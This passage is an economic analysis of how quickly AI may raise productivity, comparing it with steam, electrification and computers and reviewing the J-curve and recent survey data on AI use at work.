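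**Skills and management.** David and Wright argue that electrification alone cannot explain the 1920s. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the First World War and later legislation stopped it. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. High schools were also turning out more people who could quickly learn a new routine. Britain had a similar jump in wages and adopted the same technology, but its annual manufacturing TFP growth rose only from 0.6 percent before the war to 1.9 percent in 1924 to 1937.

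People can instruct AI in ordinary language, and AI can explain how to use it, so training operators is probably a smaller obstacle than it was for electricity. Management may be just as large an obstacle as it was then. Someone has to settle which decisions AI may make, who answers for its mistakes, and what happens to the staff whose work it takes over. If these choices are the constraint, firms in the same industry with access to the same AI will differ widely in how much they gain, and the gap will persist. If the constraint is weakening, lagging firms should catch up within months.

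### War and imitation

Part of the American delay may have come from the First World War, which David and Wright suggest held back investment in American factories and left a backlog for the following decade. If so, the gains would have come sooner and less abruptly without the war. Manufacturing TFP accelerated much more smoothly in Japan, where it grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1908 to 1920 and by 4.3 percent in the 1920s, while American growth jumped from 0.2 to 5.3 percent.

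Countries that electrified later did it faster. Japan depended entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its transition to electric power was more complete than America's. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Neither country had to repeat the decades of trial and error in which American engineers worked out how to use electric motors.

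A way of organising work that succeeds is much easier to copy when it consists of software. The first firms to reorganise around AI might therefore take years to get it right, and the rest might then follow quickly. Measured productivity would change little during the first phase and rise abruptly in the second. Until that rise, it would be hard to distinguish this pattern from the period before a fast takeoff.

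### Steam and the wider record

Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to yearly growth in British labour productivity:

| Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
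| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Crafts put the lag at about 80 years in this working paper, and in the 2004 published version he dated the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as any help steam gave industries in clustering together. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards. Even so, a contribution of 0.4 points a year would have been hard to see in national statistics at the time.

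Steam's gains were delayed for different reasons than electricity's, because early steam engines were expensive to run. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Steam did not overtake water as a source of power in Britain until after 1830. Much of the later improvement came from high-pressure engines, which required better boilers. Electric motors, by contrast, worked well decades before most factories made good use of them. AI is improving far faster than steam engines did, so the history of electricity is a better guide to AI's likely delay than the history of steam.

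Two or three famous technologies make a poor basis for a forecast, and economists have tried to widen the sample. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated each country's *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there, from the shape of the curve that its use followed. The average was 45 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner, and in the 2008 draft of the paper, each decade's delay in the date of invention shortened the lag by 4.3 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with very large differences between them:

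| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Some of this decline is an artefact of when the data end, because a technology invented in 2009 cannot show a forty-year lag by 2023. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to spread, so most of the decline is probably real. The decline is also uneven. Solar power and electric cars, which need new physical equipment, had lags about as long as those of 1880s technologies, although their lags depend heavily on which early prototype counts as the invention.

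If adoption lags started at electricity's 49 years and fell by a steady 4.3 years a decade, they would reach zero for technologies invented in the mid-1990s. A lag of zero is about right for generative AI. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, whereas the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread that widely.

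The date a technology arrives is a weak guide to its economic effects. Electric motors arrived in American factories in about 1883 and still drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in 1899. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that rich and poor countries converged in when they got new technologies but diverged in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies at only 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. The figures for mobile networks look much better, but they count everyone a network covers, including people who don't use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that the familiar S-shaped curve stops fitting once intensity of use is included. Extrapolating such a curve from the share of firms that have tried AI could therefore mislead.

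Existing phones and computers could deliver AI almost anywhere at once, so its fast arrival was to be expected in all three cases and has a likelihood ratio close to one.

### Whether the precedent applies

The larger sample only partly solves the problem of small numbers, because most of its technologies, such as synthetic fibres and heart surgery, never had the potential to change the whole economy. Economists could instead study a larger number of general purpose technologies, and some have drawn up long lists that include the waterwheel, the railway, the laser and the factory system. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suspect that some entries are parts of others. That leaves too few independent cases to tell whether electrification's forty years were typical or depended on American buildings, immigration law and a world war.

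Another objection is that no earlier technology could do the work needed to adopt it. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor and train foremen to use it. AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's systems, and a sufficiently capable AI could study how the company works, propose a better arrangement and teach the staff to use it. If so, adoption would speed up as AI improved, and the lags seen with steam and electricity would be of very little use in predicting how long AI adoption will take.

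This is a serious objection, but the bottleneck argument applies to adoption too. A company might need three years of technical work and two years of negotiation, approvals and staff changes to reorganise around AI. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from 5 years to 2.3. Making it a hundred times faster saves only about three more months. The total would fall below a year only if AI also sped up the negotiation, approvals and staff changes, or if the company faced competitors that never needed them.

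Electrification offers a rough test of what happens when someone else does the technical work. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free, with engineers to advise on their use. Devine thinks utilities played an important part in spreading unit drive, especially in the 1910s, but they had less success with firms that already generated their own power. Even with this help, the transition took another two decades.

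AI could repeat that offer to every firm at once and at very low cost, which no utility could. If it does, companies should take less time to get from buying an AI system to relying on it for routine work, and they should spend less on consultants and engineers for each dollar of AI they buy. Declines in both, at hospitals and manufacturers as well as at software firms, would be good evidence that the electrical precedent no longer holds.

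## Computers, the missing productivity gains and their late arrival

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than electric motors, because they also process information and economists have much better data on them. Like motors, they were slow to raise productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

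Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, recount how the paradox arose and then went away. Labour productivity in American business grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but growth then slowed sharply for more than two decades while computers became more powerful and common. It picked up in the mid-1990s, although the first official figures missed this. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimate annual growth at 1.56 percent from 1974 to 1995, 3.06 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.56 percent again from 2004 to 2012. After nine years, the extra 1.5 points a year had made output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but still gradual diffusion.

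Leading economists missed both the speedup in productivity growth and the later slowdown. In 1993, Paul Krugman dismissed the idea that the gains were delayed and worried that productivity growth might fall further. In 2007, Jorgenson and his co-authors projected growth of 2.5 percent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s, although Byrne and colleagues' dating implies that the slowdown had already begun.

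### Making computers, buying them and everything else

Growth accounting distinguishes between the gains from making computers and the gains from using them. A chip factory that gets more computing power out of the same labour and materials raises TFP in its own industry, and national TFP rises in proportion to the industry's size. Economists usually infer these gains from prices. If computer prices fall while the cost of making a typical product does not, computer makers have probably become more efficient.

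When an insurance company buys the computers, its clerks produce more per hour, but TFP rises only if the insurer gains more than a normal return on what it paid, perhaps because it has also found a better way to handle claims. Any excess return is counted as TFP in the rest of the economy.

The table gives Byrne and colleagues' breakdown in percentage points a year. Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communication equipment, plus the semiconductors in them.

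| Source of labour productivity growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Changes in the make-up of the workforce | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Adjustment costs and intensity of use | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Total (may differ because of rounding) | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

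Growth rose by 1.5 percentage points after 1995. Making and buying IT accounted for 0.73 points of the rise, or about half, and total factor productivity in the rest of the economy accounted for the other 0.77.

Studies whose data end earlier attribute more of the productivity speed-up to IT. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributes about two-thirds of the speed-up between the first and second halves of the 1990s to IT use and more efficient computer production. Jorgenson and colleagues, who use a broader measure of output that includes housing, attribute almost 80 percent of the speed-up between 1973–95 and 1995–2000 to IT. In their estimates, investment in IT added 0.61 percentage points, TFP growth in IT production added 0.34, and TFP growth in the rest of the economy added 0.28.

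After 2000, growth in IT investment fell from 22 percent a year to less than 2 percent. But labour productivity growth rose again, from 2.70 to 3.09 percent a year on this broader measure, and IT accounted for only 24 percent of the improvement over the pre-1995 rate. Much of the gain outside the IT industries therefore came after the boom in computer buying had ended.

This could mean that firms were getting the full benefit of computers they had bought years before. Jorgenson and his co-authors cite studies by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and others that connect TFP growth with earlier growth in IT capital. But they also consider it plausible that the gains were partly cyclical. Total hours worked fell slightly between 2000 and 2005, and layoffs can raise output per hour for a while. Only the first explanation would give reason to expect a similar delay in productivity gains from AI.

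### Why the gains came late

One explanation for the missing productivity gains is that there were too few computers to raise growth much. Even a rapidly growing input adds little to growth while its share of income is small. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up less than 1 percent of the economy's inputs between 1980 and 1992, and contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27 percent annual growth in output. Even that contribution required the stock of computers to grow by more than 20 percent a year.

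In the late 1990s, the fall in IT prices accelerated from about 3 percent a year to 7 percent, and firms responded by buying much more IT. By 2000, it made up about a third of American business investment. On this account, the late arrival of the productivity gains was never much of a paradox. The account does well at explaining the gains from buying IT and is consistent with the gains from making it, but it does not explain why TFP rose so much in the rest of the economy.

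Another possibility is that computers raised output all along and statisticians failed to count the increase. Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman found in 1996 that measured productivity growth was slowest among unincorporated businesses, whose output is hardest to measure. But Martin Baily and Robert Gordon had concluded in 1988 that growing measurement error explained only a small part of the slowdown. Ordinary mismeasurement also fits the dates badly, because measurement would have had to improve abruptly around 1995 and deteriorate again around 2004 to explain the whole pattern. Still, Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that mismeasured trade prices account for about an eighth of the revival in labour productivity.

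The explanation that matters most for AI is that firms had to reorganise before computers were much use to them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied individual firms and found that the returns to computers grew over several years. We would expect this if a new computer system pays off only after a firm has redesigned jobs, retrained staff and changed who makes which decisions. Jorgenson and colleagues accept that firms typically need large investments of this kind, but note that these investments are difficult to include in national growth accounts. Firms record their computers as an asset, but not the months managers spent working out how to use them.

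### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how uncounted investment distorts measured productivity. When a firm's employees spend a month redesigning its ordering system, they create something that will be useful for years. Statisticians would count a new warehouse as output, but they don't count the redesigned system, so the firm seems to produce less with the same labour. Later, the system helps the firm produce more. Because the system isn't counted as an input, the extra output looks like a rise in TFP.

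In simplified form:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − rise in unmeasured investment + extra output from unmeasured capital

with both of the last two terms as a percentage of output. Early on, investment is rising and there is little capital to benefit from, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off or falls while the capital keeps producing, so measured growth is too high. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

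Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with constant hours and ordinary capital and no improvement in technology. Firms then start to reorganise around a new technology. Each unit they invest in reorganising adds 0.25 units to output in every later year, and nothing wears out.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Unmeasured capital at start of year | True output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
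|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100.00 | 99.00 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100.25 | 98.25 | −0.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 100.75 | 98.75 | +0.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 101.25 | 100.25 | +1.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 101.50 | 101.50 | +1.2% |

True TFP growth is zero in every year because all the extra output comes from capital that firms paid for. Measured TFP growth turns positive in the third year, when firms hold investment steady, and peaks in the fourth, when they reduce it.

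If everything else added 2 percent a year, the official figures would show growth of about 1 percent in the first two years and 3.5 percent in the fourth. This swing is bigger than the actual change after 1995, and it requires unmeasured investment of no more than 2 percent of output. Nine years of fast growth are much harder to reproduce. From its low point in the second year, measured output in the example rises by only 3.3 percent, compared with the 14 percent that the computer revival added.

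So the J-curve probably isn't the main explanation for the revival. Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel reached a similar conclusion by estimating investment in intangible assets, which are lasting non-physical assets such as training and better organisation. According to Jorgenson and colleagues, the three found that this investment was important but did not explain why productivity growth rose after 1995.

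The correction to the level of productivity could still be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that including intangible investment related to computer hardware and software raises American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. If that gap had built up evenly over thirty years, the official figures would have understated TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year.

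In the example, the official level of TFP is too low for the first three years and too high from the fourth. If the official level was still too low in 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark, hidden investment in computing was still outweighing its returns. The low part of a J-curve can evidently last a very long time when a technology keeps improving and firms keep finding new uses for it. AI is improving much faster than computers did, so firms could be reorganising again before the last reorganisation has paid off.

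### AI in factories and offices

Some of the best firm-level evidence on AI comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask plant managers how much they used AI in tasks such as quality control and maintenance, and which technologies, such as machine vision, they used. They combined the answers into an index.

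In 2021, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 percent lower TFP, after adjusting for size, industry, management practices and other digital technology. A separate dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms allows each firm to be compared with its own past. In that data, a one standard deviation increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2 percent. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), finds that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict whether it uses AI, so the lower productivity is probably not just the result of struggling plants adopting AI first.

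Firms that were already using AI in 2017 did better over the next four years. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while manufacturing as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent. Sales and labour productivity also grew faster at these firms.

This looks like a J-curve, but the later gains were measured only in firms that survived until 2021. If AI helped some firms and put others out of business, the survivors would show gains even if the average adopter gained nothing.

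The losses also seem to have been mostly real and not an artefact of uncounted investment. Half-finished goods piled up in the plants, and managers bought robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss in TFP came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. In Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's model, firms build up hidden capital during the dip, but some of these plants were destroying it, and there is no reason to expect that to raise productivity later.

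McElheran and colleagues also estimate that one standard deviation more AI use lowered TFP by 44 percent. They compared plants whose managers saw a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not, arguing that such expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose adoption depended on having that expertise, and the researchers do not think it is typical. It is also fragile because plants without the obstacle used only about 8 percent more AI. If expertise affected productivity in any other way, even slightly, the method would greatly magnify the error. The abstract of the Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described the findings as "causal evidence", but the abstract of the December 2025 draft does not use that phrase.

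These results are about older AI systems that make predictions from a factory's data. Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, and the survey came before ChatGPT. Using a chatbot does not require rearranging a production line, so I expect a smaller dip in offices than in factories, although this is uncertain.

Generative AI has shown much larger gains on single tasks than across whole firms. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which call-centre staff became 14 percent more productive and programmers completed a task 56 percent faster. It also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey, mostly of large corporations, in which 80 percent of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's earnings.

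A J-curve would produce this gap, but so would bottlenecks, which could keep profits flat however long the firm waits. The studies tested systems from around 2023, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the gains on single tasks are probably larger now. The survey is also more than a year old, so both results are weak evidence of what firms are gaining today.

The end of the computer revival also affects how we should read the AI figures. Baily and colleagues distinguish technologies like the light bulb, which add to productivity growth only while people are adopting them, from general purpose technologies, which add to it for longer. They think generative AI is a general purpose technology. But they point out that existing trends include gains from earlier IT, which are fading. If older technology contributes 0.3 percentage points less to growth than it used to and AI contributes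 0.5, total growth rises by only 0.2 points. Comparing growth with the old trend would then understate AI's contribution by more than half, even without a J-curve.

### Could anyone show that the J-curve is wrong?

Slow productivity growth in 2027 would be about as likely if AI were following a J-curve as if it were never going to add much to growth, so it would barely help to tell which is true. The J-curve theory also doesn't fix how long the dip should last, so after each disappointing year its supporters can reply that firms are still investing.

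Anyone who argues that unmeasured investment is hiding growth has to explain where that investment is, and this limits how much growth it can hide. Suppose true output is growing by 5 percent a year while the official figures show 2 percent. If there was no unmeasured investment at the start, it would have to reach about 3 percent of true output in the first year and 8 percent in the third. Since most of this investment is people's time, about one working hour in twelve would by then have to go into reorganising around AI, which is a lot but perhaps not impossible.

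A slow takeoff would be far harder to hide. If output grew by 18.9 percent a year, enough to double in four years, while official growth stayed at 2 percent, unmeasured investment would have to exceed a quarter of all output by the second year. Employers would almost certainly notice that so many of their staff had stopped producing anything for customers. The J-curve might hide an extra point or two of growth for several years, but it is a poor reason to think that a slow takeoff is already under way without showing up in official statistics.

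Existing data cover only part of the relevant spending. The US national accounts count computers, data centres and, since 1999, software as investment. They generally do not count the time employees spend learning to use AI, redesigning processes, tidying up data or running trials alongside the old system. They usually treat fees for consultants who advise on reorganisation as a running cost.

A regular survey of firms could estimate what share of paid hours and outside spending goes on this work. Share prices give a rougher estimate, since investors often value a firm at more than its recorded assets. But share prices also reflect hopes about future profits, and in an AI boom it would be very hard to separate those hopes from the value of reorganisation already done.

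Economists could use survey data to compare firms in the same industry that bought similar AI systems but put different amounts of effort into reorganising. If the J-curve is right, the firms that reorganised more should look less productive at first and overtake the others later. If they never do, the effort did not create much valuable capital. Across the economy, measured growth should begin to recover once the share of hours going into reorganisation stops rising, as it does in the third year of the example. Anyone relying on the J-curve should say in advance how large that share is and how long the recovery should take, because otherwise almost any result will seem to fit.

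The same survey would help interpret measured growth when it eventually rises. In the example, growth is fastest when firms are winding down their investment, and it falls back to zero once the hidden capital stops growing. If productivity surges while firms are spending less time on reorganisation, they may just be collecting the returns on past work, and the surge will probably fade. If it surges while they are spending more time on reorganisation, the official figures probably understate growth, and the case for a slow takeoff is much stronger.

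## How much AI is used at work, and what has happened to jobs

AI cannot change a firm's output until the firm uses it, so survey measures of AI use should change before productivity statistics do. Most surveys measure the share of firms or workers that use AI at all, which is a poor guide to how much work AI does.

If 45 of an insurer's 100 claims handlers use AI for six hours of a 40-hour week, 45 percent of the staff use AI, but it helps with only 270 of the handlers' 4,000 hours, or about 7 percent. The insurer might also let AI settle 1 percent of claims without anyone checking the result. A takeoff depends mostly on the share of work that, like those claims, needs no person, because the supply of people limits output as long as someone has to take part in every task.

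### Use by firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating panel of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", which immediately raised the rate to 17 or 18 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census figures.

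Workers report much more AI use than firms do. In a quarterly survey of about 5,000 American adults, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The table adds figures from the same survey, taken from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, both from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

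| United States | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 33.3% (August 2024) | 45.2% (May 2026) |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (August 2024) | 39.2% (May 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (May 2026) |
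| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (May 2026) |

Other surveys give still higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025, which put adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains how all three can be right. The Census Bureau's 18 percent counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff. The Atlanta Fed's 78 percent weights firms by headcount, so one executive's yes counts for everyone at a large company. The 41 percent comes from asking workers directly.

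Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that weighting by employment also raises the Census figure for that winter, from 18 to 32 percent. Some of the remaining gap comes from employees who use AI without any formal decision by their employer. Only about 10 percent of the businesses responded, so the Census figures could be too high if firms that use AI are more likely to answer, or too low if they are less likely to. Payment records don't depend on survey responses. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses whose transactions pass through the payments company Ramp bought an AI product in September 2026, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

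Changes in wording can also create or hide a trend. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent. A year later, Willison (2026) repeated the exercise with the broader question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and got 40.7 percent for the same group, up from about 30 percent in February. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The question includes a note that this used to be called AI, but a small jump or dip this winter may just reflect the new name.

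### How deep the use goes

The worker survey gives a rough measure of how heavily users rely on AI. In late 2024, 31.0 percent of workers used AI and it assisted 4.1 percent of all work hours, so the average user had AI's help for about 13 percent of their hours. By May 2026 that share was about 14 percent, so nearly all the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues likewise find that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work have stayed flat.

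AI use at work has been described as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI. But even for reading documents to gather technical information, the task where AI use is most common, only 61 percent of the people who do it use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

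The amount of work AI does without a person is harder to measure. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 percent of firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Since 18 percent of firms used AI at the time, at most about 6 percent of all firms were using it to replace tasks or create new ones. Most firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few.

For its Economic Index, Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with its Claude models. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classified 45 percent of conversations in its Claude.ai app as automated and 52 percent as augmented.

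The 45 percent figure does not measure how much of anyone's job AI does, because the Index covers only work that people bring to Claude. It also counts a request to translate a document as automated even if the user then checks every line. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that 49 percent of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. But a task counts once Claude has done it for enough people, no matter how many workers still do it by hand.

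It is also hard to tell from chat logs whose work AI is doing. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Bick and colleagues think the software that classifies chats assigns a lawyer's brief and a scientist's report to the same generic task because it has no information about the user's job.

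The automated share has not risen steadily. It fell slightly in Claude.ai between August and November 2025, and it fell sharply between November and February in requests from outside developers' programs. Product changes may explain part of this. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, splits a job into many small requests, each recorded separately in the data. The tool is also changing how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds with Claude in the chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

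AI is used much more deeply at Anthropic, where interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Human attention then became the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Agent hours are therefore a poor measure of work done without a person. Dominguez (2026) points out in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that agents spent 80 percent of an interactive session idle, waiting for someone to reply.

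### Personal computers and the internet

Bick and his co-authors modelled their questions on the ones the government used to measure computer use between 1984 and 2003. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and nearly half did in 1993. Generative AI reached 45 percent of workers three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, so it has spread through workplaces roughly three times as fast.

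Generative AI has also spread faster than the internet. A little over half of Americans were online in September 2001, about six years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic. By May 2026, 62 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI for work or in their own time. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older technologies, because AI runs on computers and connections that people already have.

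The computer figures also show that the number of users can be a poor measure of economic effects. Between 1993 and 2003 the share of workers using a computer rose only from nearly half to a little over half, yet productivity growth roughly doubled in the middle of that decade. Firms bought better computers and found more uses for them, changes that a count of users doesn't measure.

### The adoption curve

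The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it runs out of people to reach. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that share approaches, r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the time when the share reaches half of K.

Early on, when A is far below K, the formula is close to K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by (ln 2)/r leaves this expression unchanged. Early adoption figures can therefore be the same for a technology that will level off at 40 percent of workers and one that will reach 80 percent a little later.

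The worker survey is past this early stage, but the ceiling is still uncertain. Three curves with different ceilings, fitted to the seven readings from late 2024 to May 2026, give these results:

| Assumed ceiling | r (per year) | Fitted value, spring 2026 | Forecast, spring 2027 | Forecast, spring 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 45.1% | 52% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 45.4% | 55% | 73% |
| 100% | 0.42 | 45.5% | 56% | 82% |

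All three curves pass within one point of every reading, and a survey of about 3,500 workers per round has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Even a year from now, it would be hard to tell a ceiling of 80 percent from one of 100 percent.

The problem is worse for hours of use, which matter more. Curves with ceilings of 10 and 100 percent can both match the readings of 4.1 and 6.3 percent exactly, but the projected share of AI-assisted hours in spring 2030 is 9.5 percent on the first curve and 18 percent on the second.

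The formula also assumes that the technology stays the same. If AI learns to do more kinds of work, K rises, and if it gets cheaper or easier to use, r probably rises too. A takeoff would therefore appear as a departure from any curve fitted beforehand, so forecast errors are more informative than the curve.

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared their answers with what happened, as TechInformed reported. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. In a slow takeoff, actual use should repeatedly exceed firms' expectations, because each six months would bring systems they had not planned for. That has not happened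 so far, though the comparison covers only whether firms use AI, not how much.

### AI output and revenue

Spending is another way to measure depth, since a firm that relies on AI for thousands of tasks pays for more computation than one whose staff occasionally ask it a question. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates US spending on AI computation. It starts from the electricity that AI data centres use, works out how many hours of chip time that could power, and values those hours at rental prices. On this basis, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

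They then adjusted for quality. The price of a word of AI text at a fixed level of ability fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of an answer fell by about 94 percent, and a dollar bought 16 times as much as the year before. Because 2.4 times as many dollars were spent, the output of AI services grew about 39-fold in a year. They also counted model training, which improved more slowly, and estimate that real AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

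This does not show explosive growth in the economy. The same calculation would have given enormous growth rates for computer chips for several decades, yet chips stayed a small and fairly stable share of GDP because their prices fell almost as fast as their quality rose. The estimate also assumes that AI's value to customers rises as much as its benchmark performance, which Korinek and McKelvey consider uncertain. If all of the gain did reach final output, it would have added about two percentage points to American growth in 2024 and four in 2025, figures they treat as an upper bound.

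The unadjusted dollar figures are more useful for telling the takeoff speeds apart. Korinek and McKelvey define AI GDP as the value of AI services and model training minus inputs such as electricity. It was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of American GDP, and had been growing by about 145 percent a year. At that rate it would reach $3.7 trillion in 2028, or about 12 percent of today's economy. This growth would therefore have to slow sharply within two or three years under gradual diffusion, but could continue in a slow takeoff.

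But about half of the computation goes into research and training, which developers can fund with investors' money for years without gaining customers. Revenue from customers is better evidence that AI is doing useful work. Korinek and McKelvey do not observe this revenue, so they estimate it by assuming that AI companies charge one and a half times the cost of the computation they sell. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is at least a tenfold rise in two years, while Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of revenue from AI services across the country rose about sixfold. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's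 output.

AI prices may give an earlier signal than revenue. As long as AI competes mostly with older AI, each improvement drives prices down. If AI became good enough to compete with workers, developers could set prices relative to wages, and prices might stop falling even as the amount of AI work kept growing. Korinek and McKelvey warn that growth could then appear abruptly in the official statistics.

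### What has happened to jobs

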